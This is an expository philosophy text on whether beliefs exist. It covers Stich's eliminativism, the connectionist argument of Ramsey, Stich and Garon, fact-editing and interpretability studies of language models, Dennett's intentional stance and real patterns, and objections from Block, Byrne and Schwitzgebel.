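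The reply succeeds against the argument that eliminativism contradicts itself. "There are no beliefs" isn't contradictory, and it was true of the Earth before there was life. At most, a person can't assert it without having a belief, and whether that is so depends on what asserting is. However, the argument for vital spirit is easy to reject because biologists can now explain life without vital spirit. Nobody has a comparable explanation of assertion, evidence or error that leaves out belief, which is a reason to doubt eliminativism. The proposal about a four-dimensional solid and its shadows is only a sketch of such an explanation.

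Paul Boghossian found a subtler form of the problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If someone rejects beliefs because nothing in nature could give them content, the same reasoning would show that spoken sentences have no content either. But then "Ana believes that it will rain" is neither true nor false, whereas the eliminativist wanted to say that it is false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that this argument assumes a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it is true, which many eliminativists would also reject. They concede that a theory of meaning would be hard to build without that assumption. They think this difficulty makes eliminativism implausible, but not incoherent.

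### From a false theory to no beliefs

Stich, once a leading critic of belief, came to doubt that showing everyday psychology to be badly wrong would also show that there are no beliefs.

In his 1983 book, subtitled *The Case Against Belief*, Stephen Stich argued that psychologists should classify mental states by form and ignore content. He recognised that even this didn't show that beliefs don't exist. Chairs exist, although no science has laws about them. In 1990 Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon published a more direct argument, based on neural networks. Soon afterwards Stich noticed a gap in all arguments of this kind.

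Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out the usual argument in steps:

1. "Belief" is a term of an everyday theory of the mind.
2. That theory is radically false.
3. A term of a theory refers only to things that have most of the properties the theory gives them.
4. So "is a belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it.
6. So there are no beliefs.

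The third step is close to Lewis's account of how mental terms get their meaning. William Lycan accepted the first step and was willing to accept much of the second, but rejected the third. He preferred a theory in which a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, however wrong their ideas about it were. For example, people were talking about water long before they knew what it was. Lycan thought that, similarly, "belief" will probably turn out to refer to some information-carrying state of the brain, which may have few of the properties that Ben expects.

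Each theory of reference has trouble with some cases. If any mistake in a theory stopped its terms from referring, hardly any scientific term would refer, since most theories contain some mistakes. But if a causal link to something real were enough for a term to refer, we might have to say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

Stich at first looked for a theory somewhere in between, but in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) he concluded that there isn't one for cases like this. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and he suspected that people have no clear intuitions when a theory is badly wrong. If we strike out Lewis's platitudes about belief one at a time, nearly everyone will say after the first that Ana still has beliefs, but when most have gone, many people will no longer know what to say. If Stich is right, the more thoroughly an eliminativist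 refutes the theory, the less clear it becomes that "there are no beliefs" is either true or false. He admitted that he lacked the data to defend this properly, but Lewis had already suspected something similar about "dephlogisticated air".

This argument may prove too much. Frank Jackson persuaded Stich that if it worked for beliefs, it would also work for Venus and the big bang. By 1998 Stich and Michael Bishop had a simpler objection, which concerns the fifth step. They agree that real reference must satisfy that step, but nobody has shown that the relation described in the third step does, or that Lycan's relation does. Until someone shows this, we can't use a theory of reference to decide whether beliefs exist.

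The objection doesn't settle whether belief-desire psychology is false. Philosophers often compare two cases from the history of science. Physicists continued to believe in light after learning that it is electromagnetic radiation, although many old ideas about it were wrong. But doctors stopped believing in demons as they learned more about mental disorders, because nothing in the new theories resembled one. Many cases could fall between these two, and there is no rule for how much of a theory has to survive for the things it describes to count as real. It is often more useful to ask which claims about belief are false. Scientists could find, for instance, that beliefs cause actions but that the brain doesn't store them one by one.

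(The gap runs the other way as well. Horgan and Woodward point out that the laws of everyday psychology could be true even if there were no beliefs, because they say only what happens *if* someone has a certain belief and desire.)

Stich also changed his mind about scientific psychology. Egan (2009) thought he had been right to give up eliminativism but wasn't convinced by his reasons, and she asked him whether content has a role in scientific psychology after all. Stich answered in *Replies to Critics* that it seems to. In 1983 he had assumed, "rather naïvely" as he put it, that all serious psychology would gradually become computational. Instead, psychologists who study errors of judgement, or how children come to understand other minds, constantly talk about beliefs and desires, and their fields are flourishing. He cautioned that they may be using "belief" in a sense of their own, since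 hardly any philosophers have examined how these sciences explain things.

If his earlier account was right, their success is puzzling. He had argued that attributions of content are vague and vary with the person making them, and the case of Mrs T seemed to show that they fail for people very unlike ourselves. He thinks Peter Godfrey-Smith may have found an explanation. Scientists often work with simple models that only loosely resemble what they represent, and they don't always settle in advance which features are supposed to match. If physicists and biologists make progress this way, psychologists may also be able to make progress without settling exactly what Mrs T believes.

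## Does a neural network leave room for separate beliefs?

The case of Mrs T raised doubts about the content of some people's beliefs. In 1990 Stich and two colleagues questioned whether a brain contains separate beliefs at all. If Ana's brain stores everything she knows in the same connections, it may contain no separate state that is her belief that it will rain. Ben would then have no particular belief to cite when he explains why she took her umbrella.

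### Two reasons, one action

On Davidson's account, Ana can have two good reasons to take her umbrella, the rain and her sister's wish to have it back, but act on only one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that everyday psychology takes this possibility for granted and therefore assumes propositional modularity, their term for the claim that beliefs are separate internal states, each with its own content and effects.

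The same thing happens when people draw conclusions. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came home on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he could have inferred this from his belief about the train alone, although he has long known about the hotel. People can also lose beliefs one at a time on this view. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

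Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, slightly qualifies this last claim. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so people must gain and lose beliefs in small clusters.

Most older psychological models of memory allowed for separate beliefs. In one kind, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest, or check whether a particular search through the memory reached it.

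### Sixteen facts in 73 numbers

A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and sends on a number that depends on the total. Ramsey and colleagues built a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. It had 16 × 4 = 64 weights leading into the hidden units, 4 leading into the output unit, and 5 biases, for a total of 73 adjustable numbers.

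They trained it on sixteen propositions about animals, ten true and six false. Each proposition was a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. The table shows three of them, and one that they added later:

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
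| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (second network only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

A training algorithm adjusted the 73 numbers until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

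It is hard to say which of the network's 73 numbers store the fact that dogs have fur. That proposition switches on eight input units, so the network's answer depends on the 32 weights leading out of them, the four weights into the output unit and all five biases. The answer to "Cats have fur" depends on 24 of those 32 weights and on the same output weights and biases. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs played a part in its answer about cats.

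They then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no group of differences corresponded to the new fact, whereas in an older model anyone could point to the addition.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights would also differ in many places. The codes in the table also make "fish have eggs" an exception, since two of the input units that "eggs" switches on are off for all of the other sixteen propositions. Someone could adjust the eight weights leading out of those two units until the second network treated "fish have eggs" exactly as it treats "fish have legs", without changing its other sixteen answers. The network would then have lost a single fact, as Henry did. But this works only because the other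 facts don't depend on those eight weights. "Dogs have fur" has no weights to itself, so the argument still has to be answered for facts that share their weights with others.

### If memory works like this

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if the best theory of human memory turns out to be a certain kind of neural network, it will contain nothing we could plausibly identify with beliefs, and we should conclude that there are none. The network must spread each piece of information over many weights, and its hidden units must not stand for anything we have a word for. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had described such networks, in which the numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. The network must also be a psychological theory in its own right, rather than an account of how neurons carry out some other psychological theory.

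Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs. Critics had already complained that such networks would never cope with hundreds of thousands of facts, and that a network has to go through its training again to learn something new, while Henry can learn where his keys are from a single remark. Ramsey and colleagues answered some of these complaints, but they didn't need to, because a conditional with a false "if" clause is still true. They even expected opponents such as Fodor to welcome the argument, since anyone who is certain that people have beliefs can use it to conclude that human memory is not a network of this kind.

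### Could the beliefs be somewhere else?

When the first network processes "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own pattern, so several philosophers suggested that the pattern is the belief. But a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, and a network has only one pattern at a time. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years, though they hardly ever think about it, and they believe thousands of other things at the same time.

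Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested identifying a belief with the network's *disposition* to produce a pattern of activation, rather than with the pattern itself. The network has this disposition even when it is idle, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but deny that they can act separately. The same weights underlie all of them, so there is no obvious sense in which Clouseau's disposition concerning the train could be active while his disposition concerning the hotel was not.

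Andy Clark replied that a belief can have a separate effect without being a separate part of the network. On his proposal, which Stich discusses in his 1991 paper, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur.

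Stich objected that this test fails when someone has a second reason that would have led to the same action. Suppose Ana took the umbrella purely for her sister's sake. If she had not known that her sister wanted it, she might have thought of the rain and taken it anyway. By Clark's test, her sister's wish then made no difference. Stich is right about the test, but other kinds of causes raise the same difficulty. A house with two faulty heaters may burn down because of one of them, although the other would have started a fire an hour later. A fire investigator identifies the responsible heater by tracing the fire's path, and a scientist could try to trace the process in a network the same way.

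Clark also had a more general reply, which he had begun to develop before the 1990 paper. *Beyond Eliminativism* argues that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that differ physically, and that "belief" may do this even if it picks out no separate state in anyone's head. *Dealing in Futures* goes further and treats a belief as a fact about the skills of the whole person. Clark points to patients with brain damage, whose deficits suggest that something as simple as recognising a face depends on many specialised parts. On this view, almost nothing neuroscientists could discover would show that beliefs do not exist. But the view makes Ana's two reasons harder to understand, because if her expectation of rain is a feature of Ana as a whole, it is unclear how it could play no part in her action while her wish to please her sister moved her arm.

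Egan accepts that beliefs are inner causes but rejects the assumption that only a separate part can have a separate effect. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease although, she thought, a biochemist would see nothing special in its chemical structure. Biochemists had in fact traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, but her point can be made with a better example. An economist can find out whether commuters took up cycling because bus fares rose or because petrol prices did, although no physicist could pick out either rise as a distinct physical state. Egan concludes that everyday psychology implies nothing about how the brain realises beliefs, and Bogdan also denies that it is committed to any particular design.

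Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a counterexample in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single piece of information, even though that information is spread across the network.

Two weights are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose a unit with weights 2 and 1 stores the locations of two buildings. An output of 1 means Rome, 3 means Paris and 5 means London. The code for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 1) and the code for the Colosseum is (1, −1).

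- Eiffel Tower: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which means Paris.
- Colosseum: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which means Rome.

Both facts use both weights. Now add 1 to each weight, so that they become 3 and 2.

- Eiffel Tower: 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5, which means London.
- Colosseum: 3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1, which still means Rome.

Changing both weights has changed only one of the facts. The original weights (2, 1) are the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first pair adds 3 to the answer about the Eiffel Tower and nothing to the answer about the Colosseum. The second adds nothing to the answer about the Eiffel Tower and 1 to the answer about the Colosseum. Each fact therefore has its own pair, although neither weight belongs to one fact alone.

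This works perfectly because the two codes are at right angles. With only two weights, a third building's code can't be at right angles to both, so an edit to one of the first two would disturb the third. A large network has much more room but also far more to store, so how separate its beliefs are can be a matter of degree.

Ramsey and colleagues also argued that psychologists want laws about everyone who believes that dogs have fur, but that the countless different networks that store this fact have nothing useful in common in their weights and units. Smolensky's *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology* (1991), subtitled "A case for belief", takes up this point. Putnam used the octopus to make a similar objection to identifying mental states with brain states, and a functionalist can give the same answer here. If networks that learn the same facts about dogs and cats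 regularly go on to accept that cats have legs, psychologists have a law about those networks, whatever their weights are.

### Editing a fact in a language model

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that discovering a hidden system for storing beliefs separately would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the right addresses could still erase that sentence alone. In 1990 they saw no reason to expect anything similar in a neural network. Researchers have since looked for such storage in language models, which are networks that can have billions of weights or more and learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text.

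Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that researchers can sometimes read a property off a network's activations even though the network does not use it. To show that the network does use it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. For example, when researchers erased information about grammatical number, a model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

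In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a similar method on facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They called it causal tracing, and it involves running a model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model no longer predicts "Seattle".
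3. They repeat the noisy run, restoring a few of the recorded activations at a time, to see which ones bring "Seattle" back.

Activations in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, were especially effective. Meng and colleagues suggested that parts of these layers work like a look-up table that takes a subject's name and returns facts about the subject. They then edited single facts by changing the weights in one layer, using a more elaborate version of the calculation for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. After they edited the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model also gave the new location when the prompt was worded differently, and its answers about other landmarks mostly stayed the same.

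This is weaker evidence than it seems for the covert system that would undermine the 1990 argument. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the place where causal tracing located a fact did not predict where an edit would work best. Researchers could change the model's answer by editing layers where, according to the tracing, the fact was not stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that anyone has found the original fact, because the edit may just override it.

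Edits also often fail to carry over to related facts, as teams led by Zexuan Zhong and Roi Cohen showed in 2023. For example, a model may name the new British prime minister after an edit but answer wrongly when asked who the prime minister is married to. Propositional modularity allows for some failures like this, since a person can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still look for them in the bedroom. But a belief normally combines with other beliefs to produce new ones. If an edited fact rarely does so, the researchers have changed how the model completes certain sentences without giving it anything that plays the role of a belief.

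Wanli Yang and colleagues also found, in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), that the usual tests make editing look more successful than it is, because they supply the earlier words of the correct answer as the model goes along. When models had to produce whole answers unaided, edits succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports.

Experiments that change a model's activations while it is producing an answer, but leave its weights alone, provide better evidence for separate states. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a second network that imitates the model but has parts that are easier to interpret, and used it to find features for Texas that became active on the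 way from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.

Two routes lead to the same answer, and researchers can investigate what each contributed on a particular occasion, which is close to what Clouseau's case requires. This counts against the claim that it makes no sense to ask what each contributed once a network spreads its information over many weights. But the feature that researchers swapped stands for Texas, not for a proposition. The information that Dallas is in Texas presumably lies in the connections from the Dallas feature to the Texas feature, and nobody has shown that a model keeps each such fact as a single item that all its reasoning can use.

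The results therefore support a weaker kind of modularity than common sense assumes. They come from language models, whose memory may work quite differently from Ana's, and they cover only some of what these models do. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

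## Is it enough that attributing beliefs and desires predicts behaviour?

Researchers may never find a state in a language model, or in Ana's brain, that stores only one fact. But Ben can still predict what Ana will do by assuming that she believes it will rain. For Dennett that is enough, because he holds that a believer is simply anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict, over a wide range of situations, by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

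### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances:

- From the **physical stance**, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but there are far too many variables. People mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.
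- From the **design stance**, the player assumes that the machine will work as its designers intended, and follows the steps of its program. Most people treat an alarm clock this way. They expect it to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
- From the **intentional stance**, the player assumes that the machine is rational, has information about the board and wants to win. The player then predicts that it will make the best move.

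By 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did better to ask what a good player would do. Asking this seldom identifies a single move, but Dennett later estimated that it usually rules out about nine in ten legal moves.

In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out the procedure for the intentional stance. Applied to Ana, it goes like this:

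1. Treat her as a rational agent.
2. Work out what she ought to believe, which is roughly every truth that matters to her and that her experience has made available. She has just looked out of the window, so she believes that the sky is dark.
3. Work out what she ought to want, starting with basics such as food, comfort and the absence of pain. She wants to stay dry.
4. Work out what someone with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that she will do it.

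False beliefs need a special explanation, which will mostly refer to true beliefs. If Ana has read the forecast for the wrong city, her true belief that the forecast predicted rain explains her false belief that it will rain. Ben also starts by assuming that she is perfectly rational, and lowers his estimate of her rationality when she gives him reason to.

In *Dennett on intentional systems* (1981), Stich wanted to keep the idea of an intentional system but drop its idealised rationality, which he thought was the wrong place to start. The experiments on Allais's lottery support him, because psychologists had to correct the assumption of rationality to predict what people chose. Dennett's procedure allows for such corrections, but nobody could have worked them out by asking what a rational agent ought to do.

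### A craft, an abstract theory and a science of mechanisms

In 1981 Dennett distinguished three kinds of psychology that all use the vocabulary of belief. Folk psychology is the everyday craft that Ben practises. Intentional system theory is an abstract account of what any rational system would do, given certain beliefs and desires. Decision theory and game theory are examples, and they apply equally to people, firms and machines. Sub-personal cognitive psychology studies the mechanisms inside people that make them behave more or less as intentional system theory requires. As Hoffman (2003) explains in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, Dennett hoped to connect belief with physiology by first reducing folk psychology to intentional system theory, and then intentional system theory to sub-personal cognitive psychology.

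Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub personal*, traces part of this division to Dennett's first book, which separated explanations of people and their activities from explanations of brains. For example, "Why did Ana take her umbrella?" is a question about a person, and an account of the nerve signals that moved her arm answers a different question.

This division complicates the claim that belief-desire psychology is a science. No experiment can refute the abstract theory, just as none can refute geometry. If someone's choices are inconsistent, decision theory doesn't describe that person, but its theorems still hold. But an experiment can refute the claim that a particular creature fits the theory, which is the kind of claim Heyes and Dickinson tested with rats and chicks. Belief-desire psychology is then a science to the extent that people test where the abstract theory applies and discover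 why it does. Dennett admits that they have barely begun to discover why. He thinks it is true but uninformative to say that evolution designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to, since this doesn't tell us how the machinery works.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs are more than a useful fiction. An instrumentalist could accept all of the above and still disagree. Dennett starts with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. He then has a computer add random errors and asks whether the bars are still really there.

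His answer uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Sending someone the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The dots are random if no shorter message would let the receiver reproduce the picture exactly. If a shorter message would, the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

Suppose it takes 60 bits to say "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white". Picking out one dot from 900 takes another 10 bits, because 9 bits can distinguish only 512 dots, while 10 can distinguish 1,024.

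- **9 wrong dots:** stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes 60 + 9 × 10 = 150 bits, so the bars are a real pattern.
- **90 wrong dots:** listing the exceptions one at a time brings the total to 60 + 90 × 10 = 960 bits, which is worse than sending every dot. But a more efficient code can pick out 90 dots from 900 in about 420 bits, for a total of about 480. The bars are still real.
- **450 wrong dots:** if each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code based on the bars saves anything, and the bars have gone.

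Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the way that a pattern of bars in a noisy image is real. When we describe what someone believes and wants, we summarise a vast number of their movements in a few words and treat their lapses as noise.

### One Ana, two interpreters

People can also find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Ben thinks that Ana trusts the forecast. Her colleague Cara thinks that she ignores forecasts and goes by the look of the sky. They both assume that she wants to stay dry, and they each predict on 1,000 mornings whether she will take her umbrella:

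| | Mornings | Ben right | Cara right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They predict the same thing | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| They predict different things | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 820 |

Both do much better than someone tossing a coin, and both patterns pass the test of length. A list of what Ana did takes 1,000 bits, but someone who already has the forecasts and photographs of the sky could record the 180 exceptions to either rule in fewer than 700 bits.

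On one of the 200 mornings, the forecast is for rain, the sky is blue, and Ana takes her umbrella. Ben says she believed it would rain, while Cara says she believed it would stay dry and picked up the umbrella out of habit. If the 200 mornings contain no further regularity, neither can improve their account by studying the other's successes. Dennett holds that in a case like this there may be no deeper fact about who is right.

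We could probably find out in Ana's case, for example by offering her a bet on rain. Dennett accepts that further evidence often favours one interpretation, but claims that it need not always do so. He applies this even to a case where one observer predicts that a woman called Ella will decide to kill herself and another predicts that she won't. If she does, the second observer may still have predicted everything else better, and can treat this failure as noise. Dennett accepts that details from the moments before her death would favour the first observer. But he says that anyone who had looked for such details earlier would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

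That is a poor reason for a psychologist to ignore them. If something in Ella's brain shows that she was about to act, it is evidence of what she intended, whichever stance we must take to find it.

Dennett is more convincing about where the patterns come from. Fodor would say that we can see a pattern of belief in Ana's behaviour because her brain contains a cleaner version of it, written in inner sentences, which noise partly hides. Dennett made his first pictures that way, with a program that specified exact bars and then added errors. But he also made bars by scattering black dots thickly around five vertical lines and more thinly between them. He then repeatedly chose three dots in a column at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although no instruction specified an edge. He suggests that language does something similar for belief. Ana's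 brain may be in a complicated state that matches no sentence exactly, and her attitudes look definite because she has to report them in words.

Millhouse (2021) thinks it remains unclear how much of a realist this makes Dennett, and proposes a stricter test. The test is how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If a short program can produce the interpretation, the system has the pattern in a stronger sense. This should exclude Putnam's rock, because a scheme that matches the rock's states to an automaton's has to list them one by one.

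### Between a useful tool and an inner state

In 1971 Dennett sounded like an instrumentalist. He wrote that calling a chess computer an intentional system meant that one could explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really had them. By the time of *True Believers*, he was stressing that although people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, whether they will succeed if they do is an objective fact.

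Dennett defends this with an example from Robert Nozick, in which Martians know so much physics that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, so they don't need to attribute beliefs to anyone. Dennett argues that they would still be missing something real unless they also saw that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

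Astrologers also see patterns in people's lives, but Dennett points out that people have got rich by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. He is equally doubtful of Churchland's prediction that neuroscientists will find a better pattern. A description of Ana's neurons would predict her behaviour with fewer errors, but it might be too long for anyone to use in time.

Dennett also denies that his view leaves beliefs without effects. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because it more reliably leads passers-by in New York to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to passers-by makes far more difference than changing the colour of its letters. Comparing the effects of such changes is a respectable way to identify a cause, and Adams and Dickinson did something similar when they changed what rats wanted.

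It works less well for Ana's two reasons. Suppose she took the umbrella only because her sister wanted it back, but would have taken it anyway because of the rain. Both explanations might then predict the same behaviour in every situation Ben could think of. Dennett would have to say there is no fact about which reason she acted on, whereas Davidson thought there is, and that a cause inside her determines which one it was.

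Davidson and Dennett also disagree about rival interpretations. Davidson compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without contradicting each other. Dennett thinks the interpretations can conflict, because they can lead to different predictions, as Ben's and Cara's do.

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes to both Davidson and Dennett the view that a person believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would say so. Davidson's interpreter is like an anthropologist who starts without knowing the language, while Dennett's uses Ben's methods without making mistakes. Byrne's best objection applies to both. Suppose Ana is walking alone in a wood, glimpses a rabbit, gives no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets it. For a moment she believed there was a rabbit ahead, but nobody could discover this by watching her. An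 interpreter would have to know what she would have said if she had met a hunter on the path, and no observer knows that.

Defenders of Dennett can reply that a belief depends on what Ana *would* do, whether or not anyone is in a position to know it. That seems right, but then the theory doesn't need the interpreter. Lewis's view was already like this. He also wrote about interpreting a stranger, but Byrne notes that he was asking how the physical facts about the stranger determine what the stranger believes, not how anyone could find out. Unlike Dennett, Lewis also requires an inner state that plays the role of belief.

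### Thermostats

Dennett's standard may seem to imply that almost anything has beliefs. He raises this problem himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and could correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that this isn't a success for the intentional stance, because we already knew the lectern would stay where it was.

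We can explain why a thermostat turns on the boiler by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants the room warmer. Dennett is willing to talk this way, but points out that doing so attributes very little to the thermostat. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Its "belief" is only that something is too *F*, and nothing inside it makes *F* mean "cold".

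Dennett then imagines designers improving the thermostat. They give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. They also let it choose the fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes, until almost the only interpretation that fits is that it has beliefs about the temperature of this room. Dennett sees no point at which true belief begins, so on his view the difference between a thermostat and Ana is enormous but still one of degree.

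This explains why we take Ana's beliefs more seriously, but Dennett could have been stricter with the thermostat. "It turns the boiler on below 19 degrees" is as short as any description in terms of belief, and it predicts just as well. The reasoning that excluded the lectern should therefore exclude the simple thermostat too. The thermostat also fails Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, because it never learns the effects of its actions.

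### A very large table and a puppet

Ned Block described a machine in 1981 that makes a more serious problem for anyone who judges minds by behaviour. It holds typed conversations of up to an hour, and its programmers have stored every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine works as follows:

1. The other person types a remark.
2. The machine searches its memory for a stored conversation that begins with that remark.
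3. It types the reply that comes next in the stored conversation.
4. When the person types again, it searches for a conversation that begins with all three remarks, and so on.

An hour's conversation with this machine would be like one with a sensible person. But Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, because all it does is look up its replies.

Nobody could build a machine that converses only by looking up stored conversations. If a person makes 30 remarks in an hour and can choose each one from 1,000 possibilities, the machine needs at least 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, stored conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *True Believers*, Dennett similarly argues that a brain must use some compact and flexible way of representing the world, because it has a finite number of cells and the number of situations it must handle grows explosively.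 Anything of a realistic size that talks sensibly about whatever comes up must therefore do much more than look up answers.

That is a good reply for a scientist who wants to know what behaviour is evidence of, but it doesn't answer Block, who was asking what thinking *is* and can use an impossible machine to test an answer. By his own test, Dennett also ought to count such a machine as a believer if it existed. The table is like the list of all 900 dots, and "it answers as a sensible person would" is a vastly shorter description of it, so the pattern in the table is real. Anyone who finds this absurd probably thinks it matters how the pattern got there. The replies are sensible because the programmers, not the machine, judged each of them to be sensible.

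In 1983, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body that has no brain and is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer uses an immense but finite list of what a typical human would do after any given history and stimulation. The body behaves exactly as a person would, but Peacocke says that it has no beliefs or desires and is only a Martian puppet.

Byrne thinks this verdict is debatable. He argues that neither the distance to Mars nor the Martians' intentions should matter. Shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the skull shouldn't change our opinion of the body's mental life. The case would then differ little from Block's, because the remaining objection is to the list.

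Byrne adds that an interpretationist could agree with Peacocke by letting the ideal interpreter know that the body is hollow and that its instructions come from elsewhere. This would be awkward only if the interpreter also had to know whether the Martians can think, because the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and the interpreter could never finish. But an interpretationist who lets facts about the inside count at all gives up the claim that successful prediction is enough.

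### Best theories and surface facts

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have recently defended a view they call objective interpretationism, on which beliefs and desires exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. That theory need not include inner sentences or any other structured representations. Whether tectonic plates exist likewise depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, which it does only if they help to explain what geologists observe. Goldstein and Lederman deny that such beliefs are "as if" beliefs, since nobody calls the plate under Africa an "as if" plate.

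This improves on Dennett because being part of the best theory doesn't depend on what an observer finds convenient, and because the theory has to explain behaviour as well as predict it. But geologists take plates to be real objects that push against one another and cause earthquakes, and they use every kind of evidence they can get. If psychologists may use only behaviour, the best theory of Block's machine will probably attribute beliefs to it, but if they may also open the machine, the best theory will include the table they find there. Goldstein and Lederman therefore need a reason to leave out what is inside, and the example of geology doesn't provide one.

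Schwitzgebel does offer a reason in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, which is superficialism, the view that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how they act and would act. On a purely behavioural version, even a solid balsa wood figure would believe plaid dungarees are hideous if it somehow always behaved like a person who believes this. Schwitzgebel's own version also counts what someone would feel and what conclusions they would draw, but leaves out brain states and the details of how the mind works.

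Schwitzgebel argues that these surface facts are the ones we care about. Suppose Ana believes it will rain, while a new neighbour with a completely different internal design only "schmelieves" it. The neighbour acts, feels and reasons just as Ana does. Ben would soon want one word for what they have in common, and he would find it more useful than either of the narrower words. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Scientists may discover what makes humans extraverted, but a creature with the same tendencies and a different brain would also be an extravert.

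Critics such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum find Schwitzgebel's view unscientific, because it ignores the mechanisms that a science of belief should uncover. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying mechanisms, but says the result will be a science of human beings or mammals, from which we can't tell in advance what else could have beliefs. Block's Martians, who think although their minds work differently from ours, support him on that point. Clouseau is a harder case for Schwitzgebel, because Clouseau's dispositions show that he has both beliefs about the butler's story but not which one he reasoned from.

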